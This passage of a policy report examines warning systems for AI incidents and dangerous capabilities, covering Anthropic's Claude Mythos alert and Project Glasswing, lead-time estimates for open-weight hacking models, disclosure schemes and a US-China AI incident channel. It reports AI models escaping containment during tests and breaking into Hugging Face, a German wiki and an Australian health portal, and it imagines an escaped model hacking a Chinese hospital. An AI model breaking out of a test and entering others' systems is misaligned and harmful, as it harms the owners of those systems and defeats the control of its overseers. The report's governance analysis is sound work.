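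Disclosure also exposes a company to legal scrutiny. After OpenAI described the breach, Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena and 15 states told it to preserve its documents. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting stays voluntary, open companies will attract more scrutiny than secretive ones. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not mean they had none. Cases at Meta and Google came out later. South Africa was similarly penalized for finding Omicron first. Requiring every developer to report would reduce this penalty, because no company could then gain by staying silent.

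### Sending a report to another country

Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and EU governments to exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States and its allies to make such agreements, because the AI Office will soon hold reports that would be useful to American officials. The Hugging Face breach is already an example, because both companies have their headquarters in the United States but the regulator with the clearest legal claim to a report was in Brussels.

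American state laws do little to help warnings reach foreign governments. SB 53 lets California share reports with its governor, legislature and state agencies and with the federal government, but does not list foreign governments. Some state laws put even tighter limits on sharing companies' assessments of models that they use internally. Arnold and Llerena complain that such an assessment could reveal an alarming new ability and then never leave a state agency in Illinois.

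Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to a Frontier Model Forum agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found the details of how it is used unclear. The agreement could help one developer warn another, but it does not include the governments and other outsiders whose systems an escaped model may enter.

A common form would make reports easier to share once governments decide to share them. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, the European Commission says it seeks to align its approach with the OECD's Common Reporting Framework. Companies would also need to know where to send the form. When OpenAI had information for Australia, it wrote to an address meant for the general public. The nuclear and health rules both require each government to name an office that foreign officials can reach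 at any hour.

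## Claude Mythos and warnings about what a model can do

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. This was a capability alert, a warning sent before anyone had come to harm, so there were no traces like the logs and stolen passwords left by the Hugging Face breach three months later. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, but would let selected organisations use it to repair important software before rivals built anything similar.

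### Evidence from tests

A capability alert rests on test results obtained under conditions the testers choose, whereas investigators can check an incident report against damage that has already occurred. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the AI Security Institute, a British government body, placed the model in a simulated company network and told it to take control. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But no defenders were watching the network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against good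 defences.

Tests can also understate a danger. In that first evaluation, the model failed to finish a second simulation, called Cooling Tower. Later, the version Anthropic gave its partners finished it in three of ten attempts, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. Some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of the model.

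Mythos had harmed nobody, so the OECD's incident monitor listed it for the harm its use could plausibly cause (*EU and Swiss Authorities Assess Cybersecurity Risks of Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, 2026).

A capability alert can also spread the danger it describes. Attackers who read that a model has found flaws in every major web browser learn where to look, and rival developers learn what to train for. Anthropic therefore published details only of flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. For many unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the full description, from which nobody can recover the description. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written the description by April. The hash proves only the date, so readers must wait for the fix to learn whether the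 flaw was real.

### What the model found

Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of the flaws without human steering.

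Anthropic had first told the makers of these three programs about the flaws, and they had fixed them before the announcement. Project Glasswing was its attempt to do the same for much more of the world's software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

### Who heard, and who got access

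| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 7 April | Anthropic discusses the model with US officials, and partners use it for several weeks |
| 7 April | Anthropic tells the public and names 11 partners; US officials warn the heads of large banks |
| 10 April | The Bank of Canada meets the country's main banks |
| 15 April | EU officials meet Anthropic |
| 4 May | Euro-area finance ministers discuss a model that none of their governments can use |
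| 18 May | News breaks that Anthropic will brief the Financial Stability Board |
| 1 June | News breaks that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, will get access |
| 2 June | Anthropic admits about 150 more organisations |
| 22 June | Five governments' cyber agencies issue a public warning |

The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the chief executives of other large banks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that Bessent and Powell wanted to be sure the banks were taking precautions.

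EU officials also heard quickly. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*, they met the company eight days after the announcement, far sooner than Australia heard about its Medicare portal. They complained about access to the model. Germany's central bank argued in late April that European banks could not test their defences properly without it, as The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reports. Anthropic had proposed admitting roughly 70 more organisations, but the White House blocked this for several weeks because officials feared misuse and doubted that there were enough secure facilities and monitoring for a larger group. Meanwhile, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying, was already using the model.

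Some regulators wanted faster access, but Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned that giving banks the model immediately could overwhelm the teams that would have to deal with its findings. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Politico, in remarks reported by The Decoder, that it was deeply concerning for companies rather than regulators to decide how to handle such risks.

The closest thing to an international briefing came through the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules for the G20 economies, including China. Reuters reported, 41 days after the public announcement, that Anthropic was to brief the board's member finance ministries and central banks on weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the board and is governor of the Bank of England, had requested the briefing. The board could arrange it because it already had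 a chair and regular contact with its members, but its remit is finance and it has no role in protecting hospitals or power grids.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the project's new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. The company estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Ten days later the US government barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5.21 p.m. without details of the security concern, and that to comply, the company had to switch both models off for every customer. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that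 the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find.

The order did not cover Mythos Preview, and by August vetted organisations could use Mythos 5. But foreign defenders had learned that an American order could cut off their access to a tool overnight. A government that relies on another country's model to act on an alert needs an agreement on access to the model as well as a promise to share information.

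On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued their own public capability alert. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). Such agencies mostly give long-standing advice, such as installing updates, restricting access and keeping logs. Organisations excluded from Glasswing could follow this advice without Mythos, so they were not helpless.

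### How long defenders had

This alert's lead time runs from 7 April until anyone can run an equally skilled model without safeguards. Open-weight models matter most here because their makers cannot monitor or withdraw them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity in October 2026. Counting that gap from the announcement, the lead time would end between early October and early November.

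Other evidence suggests different dates. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, likewise judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February. But Mythos Preview was an unusually big jump. Epoch AI estimated that its skill at exploiting flaws was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a likely range of three to 13. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the old trend, they will need about another seven months to reach Mythos, or 11 to 14 in all.

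| Basis for the estimate | When anyone could run a model like Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| AISI's gap of 4–7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI's gap of 6–7 months | October to November 2026 |
| Anthropic's June forecast that many other companies would have such models in 6–12 months | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| Open-weight models stay 4–7 months behind the old trend | March to June 2027 |

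The skills needed for an attack may also spread at different speeds. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on 14 August that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which measures skill at turning a flaw into a working attack, it scored 54.4% against 78.0%. Epoch AI considers CyberGym nearly saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them, so the first result may overstate GLM-5.3's relative ability. Even so, the lead time for finding flaws may have been under five months, while the lead time for exploiting them was longer. Six months is probably the sensible figure to plan on, because preparing too early does defenders much less harm than preparing too late.

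Several things could shorten it:

- **Copying.** A developer can train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, a practice called distillation. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had done this with two American models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios.
- **Theft or leaks.** Unauthorised users got into Mythos through private channels soon after its limited launch, according to The Next Web. If someone stole the model's files, the lead time would end at once.
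- **Release of a closed model with weak safeguards.** Attackers would not need to wait for an open-weight model if they could get around the protections on a commercial one.
- **Targeted training.** Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking skill by having it practise on cyber tasks, using the same base model as GLM-5.2.

Z.ai also showed that an open-weight developer can leave a little time between announcing a model and releasing it. It announced GLM-5.3 about two weeks before the planned release of the model's weights, gave selected security partners access first and said it would use the delay to strengthen safeguards. An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. But two weeks is short, and Z.ai accepted that it could not control what people did with the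 model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Repairs fell behind discoveries

Six months is much longer than the 14 days the water utilities needed in the invented example, but Glasswing's defenders had thousands of flaws to fix. In an update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own systems. The company's separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects had produced 6,202 suspected serious flaws. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 62% as real and serious, which implies nearly 3,900 real, serious flaws in total. Anthropic had reported about 530 to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and they had fixed 75. About six weeks after the alert, roughly 2% of the expected total had a fix.

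That figure makes the effort look worse than it was. Anthropic was still early in the 90 days that security researchers normally allow for a repair, and some fixes had probably gone uncounted. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they had received the warnings but had too few people to keep up with them. Companies repairing their own code did better. Customers of another Anthropic tool fixed 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

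A software fix can alert attackers to the flaw it repairs. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update, and anyone can work out what was wrong by comparing the old code with the new. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Developers therefore need to shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it to users.

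### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

Security researchers have long used coordinated vulnerability disclosure to warn about software flaws without helping attackers. The finder tells the software's maker privately and the public later. By convention, the finder waits 90 days, or until about 45 days after the repair if that comes sooner. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act on the report.

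Joe O'Brien and colleagues adapted the idea to AI models in the 2024 proposal from IAPS, which has three roles:

1. A finder, such as a developer, a government tester or an independent researcher, sees evidence of a dangerous capability and reports it.
2. A coordinator inside the US government receives the report, judges its importance and passes the significant ones on.
3. Defenders, meaning working groups led by named agencies, study the danger and prepare for it, with as much time as possible before the public finds out.

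In one of the proposal's worked examples, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the company and the government use that skill to protect critical infrastructure. Glasswing took a similar approach two years later, but without an independent coordinator. Anthropic chose the defenders, and the White House could reject them. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the right organization to run the work.

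The comparison with software flaws has limits. The maker of a program can repair a flaw in it, and the danger is mostly over once users install the repair. No single repair exists for a dangerous capability, because the developer can restrict only its own models and other developers will reach the same capability. Everyone whose systems it threatens has to defend them. This makes the choice of whom to tell more important and a fixed deadline for disclosure harder to set.

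O'Brien and colleagues also found that nobody agreed on which capabilities were dangerous. They expected vague definitions to lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability and others to stay silent for fear that a report would fall outside legal protection. They wanted stronger reporting requirements and legal clarity for people outside government who report.

*An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, a companion memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, act as coordinator. After June 2026 a developer might hesitate to report an alarming result there, since an export control order had just forced Anthropic to switch off two models. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) preferred the National Institute of Standards and Technology for a voluntary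 reporting hub, partly because it does not enforce rules. People who report could stay anonymous to everyone but the hub's staff. The institute seems the better choice for receiving reports, although an agency without enforcement powers could do little about a company that never sends one.

The scheme covers only the United States, and IAPS accepts that extending it would need further work. European hospitals run the same operating systems as American ones, but no step in the scheme requires the coordinator to tell Europe.

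### Whether the warning was hype

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated its warnings, since a frightening model is good publicity. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch.

Epoch AI's review partly supports both sides. It finds a clear leap in exploiting flaws. The evidence of a leap in finding them is weaker, because Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much money. Serious flaws published by 21 organisations rose 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% in May, but the rise could be due to a better model, a bigger budget or both. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The program's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model beat earlier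 tools.

A warning can serve a company's interests and still be accurate. In this case, outsiders could check the warning against AISI's tests and the partners' repairs. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of the browser with Opus 4.6. A channel that accepts capability alerts should have outsiders test the claims before passing them on widely, provided the tests take days rather than months.

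### Who else a warning helps

Rivals and attackers learn something from any public alert. Z.ai described its own access scheme in terms close to Anthropic's, and another Chinese firm, 360, claimed in June that it had built a system equal to Mythos. Neither proves that the announcement sped anyone up, since Chinese models were already improving quickly. But if Anthropic had said nothing, the thousands of organisations outside Glasswing would have had no reason to hurry. Telling the public that the danger exists while giving the methods only to those who can repair the software seems a reasonable compromise.

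Early access is also worth money. The first partners were mostly very large companies, and Anthropic would charge them for the model after their free credits ran out. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in May, while the EU was pressing Anthropic for Mythos, OpenAI was offering the European Commission its own new model. Anthropic can answer that it gave up the larger income from a general release, and that it admitted water and power organisations as the programme grew. But a company should not be the only judge of which defenders matter most. An independent coordinator could choose defenders by how much harm an attack on them would cause.

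Governments pose a harder problem because an agency that learns of a flaw may keep it for spying or sabotage instead of getting it fixed. The NSA's use of Mythos makes this a practical concern, although it is unclear from The Next Web's report whether the agency used it for attack or defence. Anthropic's announcement also said that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. A Chinese official could easily read that as a reason to build the same offensive capabilities.

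Reporting flaws directly to the software's maker is the best protection, because no government can use a flaw as a weapon once it is fixed. An alert sent abroad could then describe the model's capabilities and what defenders should do, without including a working attack. An agency with its own access to such a model could still search for flaws and keep them secret.

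## The AI incident channel between the United States and China

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most powerful AI models, so these two governments are the most likely to need an early warning from each other. In September 2026 they agreed to open a direct channel for AI incidents. Sun Chenghao, who studies international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks it could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

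### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. American officials called the discussion "candid and constructive", and Chinese officials called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive" (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). The two governments issued no joint statement. They later agreed to a second round (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*) but did not hold it while Biden was president. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest. The clearest one came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

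Trump and Xi agreed to revive the talks in Beijing in May 2026, while relations over AI were getting worse. On 8 September three American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. According to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), the talks planned for that month were to be the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

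Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how the system would work. The proposal left out the dispute over American controls on chip exports, and China had not yet accepted it, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to a channel. They agreed so quickly partly because they left the difficult details for later.

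Bessent discussed the channel again in a speech on 10 November, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in control of the technology.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). They do not seem to have settled anything about how the channel would work. As of early December, neither government appears to have published rules for the channel or announced that it is open, and it is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November meeting took place.

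### Two official texts

The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes the AI passages from both side by side.

| | White House | Chinese government |
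|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Scope of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers, but the Chinese text kept "AI" throughout. The two terms probably cover the same events, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI. However, researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid sending a notice could argue that no such system had yet had an incident.

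The wording on the channel itself is nearly identical. The two countries "agree to establish" a line, but give no date for opening it. AI takes up three sentences in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). According to the same text, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It is unclear whether an incident with a military AI system would go through the military line, the AI channel or both.

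### What neither government has made public

Nobody outside the two governments knows which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notice would contain (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). As of 17 November, public statements still did not name the people who would staff the channel or explain what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The health rules and the nuclear Convention at least name a contact office and specify what a notice must contain.

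Bessent's remarks are the best clues to what would trigger a report. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and by November he was speaking of serious incidents involving a country's own models. If the final rules follow those remarks, each government will report on its own companies and judge for itself what counts as serious. The WHO's rules have the same weakness, because each government answers the four questions about its own outbreaks.

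A national security test would also exclude most of the 2026 incidents. The model that entered Australia's Medicare portal reached only statistics, and the agents that took over the German wiki stole nothing. Officials could reasonably have disagreed about whether the Hugging Face breach met the test. The signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, when a warning would have helped most, would almost certainly not have met it.

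The channel also lacks a reliable source of information about incidents, since US federal law does not clearly require developers to report escaped models and China's reporting rules mainly concern unlawful content. Even with the channel staffed around the clock, either government could have nothing to send because a developer had not reported an incident.

### How earlier lines performed

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by telegram. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the ambassador, remembered hoping that the messenger who collected them would not stop to chat with a girl on the way (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the following year.

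| Line | Ordinary traffic | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow hotline, 1963 | Test messages every hour | Leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and other crises |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1988 | Thousands of notices a year under arms control treaties | The United States used them in 2016 to warn Russia about interference in its election |
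| US-China presidential line, 1998 | Occasional calls between leaders | Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton for a week after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 |
| US-China defence telephone link, 2008 | Calls by appointment, with 48 hours' notice | China refused a call in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon |

An AI channel might carry messages like one sent over the hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1967. On 8 June, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the planes were going only to investigate. Soviet radar operators might otherwise have taken them for an American intervention in the war.

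The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in Washington and one in Moscow, handle more routine business. Their staff are on duty around the clock and exchange written notices in fixed formats about missile launches, inspections and the movement of weapons. Under the New START treaty alone, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023, nearly six a day, before Russia suspended its participation. In 2013 they added cyber incidents to the centres' work. The United States used that arrangement to send its 2016 warning, but Russia's reply revealed little.

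American attempts to reach Chinese leaders in an emergency have gone much worse. The Belgrade bombing killed three Chinese journalists, and Clinton wanted to apologise and explain that it was an error, but Jiang did not take a call until 14 May, seven days later. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days. Chinese officials did not answer American diplomats' calls, and the ambassador waited about 12 hours for a first meeting. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that such calls had rung for hours in an empty room.

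### Why some lines are used and others are not

Routine traffic explains part of the difference. Officers who exchange six notices a day know that the equipment works and who is at the other end, and a message does not necessarily mean that something is seriously wrong. The US-China lines mostly stay silent until there is an emergency, so even answering one becomes a political act.

A Chinese duty officer who answers a call has no authority to speak for the country until its leaders have agreed on a position, which may take days after a deadly collision. Written messages ease this problem because an officer can accept one without replying. The Washington-Moscow hotline carried text from the start, partly to avoid mistakes in live translation.

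Beijing has also sometimes had reasons not to answer. Many Chinese strategists believe that reliable crisis lines make it safer for American ships and planes to operate near China's coast, which China wants them to stop doing. China also uses silence and cancelled meetings to show anger. It called off three sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China does give notice when doing so serves its interests. In September 2024 it told the United States in advance that it was about to fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, since an unexplained launch could have been dangerous for China too.

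A working hotline does not ensure that a government will use it. The Washington-Moscow hotline had been operating for more than 22 years when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, but nobody used it to give the West an early warning.

So far the AI channel looks more like the other US-China hotlines than the US-Russia ones, because neither government has announced any regular messages for it. Its most plausible use also looks uncomfortably like the situation after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. If an American model accidentally harmed a Chinese hospital, an American official would be calling to explain the mistake to a government whose citizens were furious about it.

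### An escaped model in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company is testing a model for hacking skill, and the model gets out and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. Chinese investigators see thousands of actions an hour coming from rented servers in the United States, and have to decide whether criminals, a faulty test or an American intelligence agency is responsible. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that distrustful governments with little time could take a technical failure like this for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

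China could use the channel to ask what was happening, but the American official might truthfully answer for several days that nobody knew, just as OpenAI did not know at first that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. If the channel required 48 hours' notice, as the defence link does, an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face would be over before the call took place.

If the American official does have an answer, the harder problem is proving it. An intelligence agency caught breaking into a hospital would also say, "It was a test that went wrong." The company could show that its model was responsible by sending the times of the break-in and the passwords the model used, which the hospital could check against its own records. OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed their link in much this way. But those details prove only who did it, and to show that it was an accident, the company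 would have to hand over the test's instructions and the model's record of its reasoning. It would be very reluctant to give these to a rival country's government.

The message could still be worth sending. It could identify for the hospital the systems the model had entered and confirm that the company had switched the model off, and Chinese investigators could check both claims against what they saw on the network. Chinese officials would be more likely to believe it if they had already received notices about smaller incidents through the same channel and found them accurate.

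### Three designs for the channel

The fullest proposal for a U.S.-China channel is *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report by Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren published by the think tank IAPS. They model the dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft. Godek and Elmgren conclude that the two countries can keep such talks going when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The AI dialogue would have four tasks: agreeing on what counts as an incident, sharing information routinely, setting up notification procedures, and reviewing incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry.

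This design addresses the lack of routine traffic, and the review after an incident would give each side a chance to check what the other had told it. However, the maritime talks it is modelled on were among those that China called off in August 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024, although a collision was as likely as ever in the meantime. The regular talks on cybercrime that Barack Obama and Xi agreed to in 2015, with a hotline attached, also lapsed after 2017. Godek and Elmgren also propose adapting existing defence channels for military AI, much as Washington and Moscow added cyber incidents to their nuclear centres.

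Xiao would start smaller, with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, and these could grow into a more formal crisis mechanism as the dialogue matured. They could report major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour in frontier models, serious AI-enabled cyber events, failures affecting critical infrastructure and software vulnerabilities. That list is wider than Bessent's because it includes unexpected behaviour even when it has hurt no one. Contact points are easy to set up, and the governments could name them before agreeing on any definitions.

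Xiao also identifies an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who understand frontier models mostly work in companies and universities, while governments hold the power to manage a national crisis. Diplomats staffing a contact point would have to call the developer before they could answer even a simple question. Lim and Kok name private companies as a key element missing from the American proposal. Godek and Elmgren would bring industry into the subgroups, which seems necessary, although companies may speak less freely when officials of a rival government are present.

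A more modest approach is to expand technical exchanges, which would also help the warning channel. For five years the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua have held unofficial talks in neutral countries on AI in national security, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The newsletter ChinaTalk suggests an official working group that would begin with easy forms of information sharing and move on to closer cooperation. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods fits this approach, as does a Chinese scholar's suggestion, in the newsletter AI Safety in China, that the two countries run joint or parallel exercises on AI scenarios and discuss terminology.

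Exercises are probably the most useful item, because they give officials a reason to use the line before they need it. Exchanging testing methods would also help. If American and Chinese testers knew how the other side measured hacking skill, a notice that a model had passed some threshold would mean the same thing to both governments. But a technical exchange alone would not oblige either side to warn the other.

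### The case against expecting much

Any version of the channel could be used for spying. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials have argued AI safety talks are worthwhile partly because they reveal China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument gives Chinese officials good reason to share as little as possible. A useful incident notice would reveal what a model can do, how its developer noticed the problem and which software flaw the model exploited, all of which an intelligence agency could use. Both sides have reason to worry. Xiao recounts that China's national vulnerability database described a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a backdoor, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. An honest notice about a weakness could serve as evidence for another ban.

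Some American sceptics fear that the talks could lead to binding limits or global governance. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns against drifting towards enforceable limits on American companies, which it says would let other countries catch up. It points out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A duty to send notices would not limit what any company builds, so this is a weak objection to the channel itself. It may still affect the channel's design, because officials who fear drift will resist written rules. Without such rules, each side can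 decide case by case whether to warn the other.

Xiao sees politics on both sides interfering with the dialogue. The United States wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's AI industry as a threat, and China asks for technical talks but has not published an agenda. Xiao advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The United States tightened its chip restrictions shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, which went ahead anyway. That is a mildly encouraging sign of the leaders' willingness to talk, but it gives little indication of whether either side will let its technical staff speak frankly.

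The best-supported worry so far seems to be that the channel will reassure people without doing much. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the line was an easy way to build confidence but questioned whether anyone would use it effectively. He expects companies in both countries to keep pressing for an advantage whatever happens. A government that faces questions about AI risk can point to the channel as proof that it has acted. The Washington-Moscow hotline went into service 71 days after the two governments signed the agreement for it. By 5 December, the same time had passed since the White House announced the AI channel, and there was no public sign of a working line. The hotline shows how quickly governments can set up a line when they want to, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the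 1963 agreement already specified the equipment and the cable route.

Supporters disagree about whether trust has to come first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that substance would follow only after the two sides had built trust. Sun argues that an alert system does not require strategic trust, only that both countries accept they are vulnerable. The hotline supports Sun's view, since Washington and Moscow trusted each other very little in 1963. But both had just come close to nuclear war, and no AI incident has frightened Washington and Beijing in the same way. Ruhl argues that governments should not wait for an AI equivalent of the missile crisis. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Biden's former national security adviser similarly argues that intense competition makes diplomacy essential.

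### What the line leaves out for everyone else

The passages on AI in the two official texts mention no country other than the United States and China. When a party to the nuclear Convention reports an accident to the IAEA, the agency must notify its members, and the WHO told all its member states about the illness on the MV Hondius. Under the AI agreement, as far as anyone has described it, Washington could warn Beijing without either government having to tell other countries.

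A working US-China channel would not have brought Australia OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal any sooner. Nor would it speed up warnings to a hospital in Brazil or a bank in Kenya, which may run the same software as American and Chinese organisations and have fewer people to repair it. Warnings about open-weight models matter especially to such countries, because anyone in the world can download one of these models and use it against them.

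The two governments may share an interest in keeping some incidents quiet. Both want their companies to sell models abroad, and a confidential notice lets them settle a problem privately without alarming customers. Confidentiality can be useful while engineers are fixing a weakness, but because the channel has only two parties, nobody else can insist that it end.

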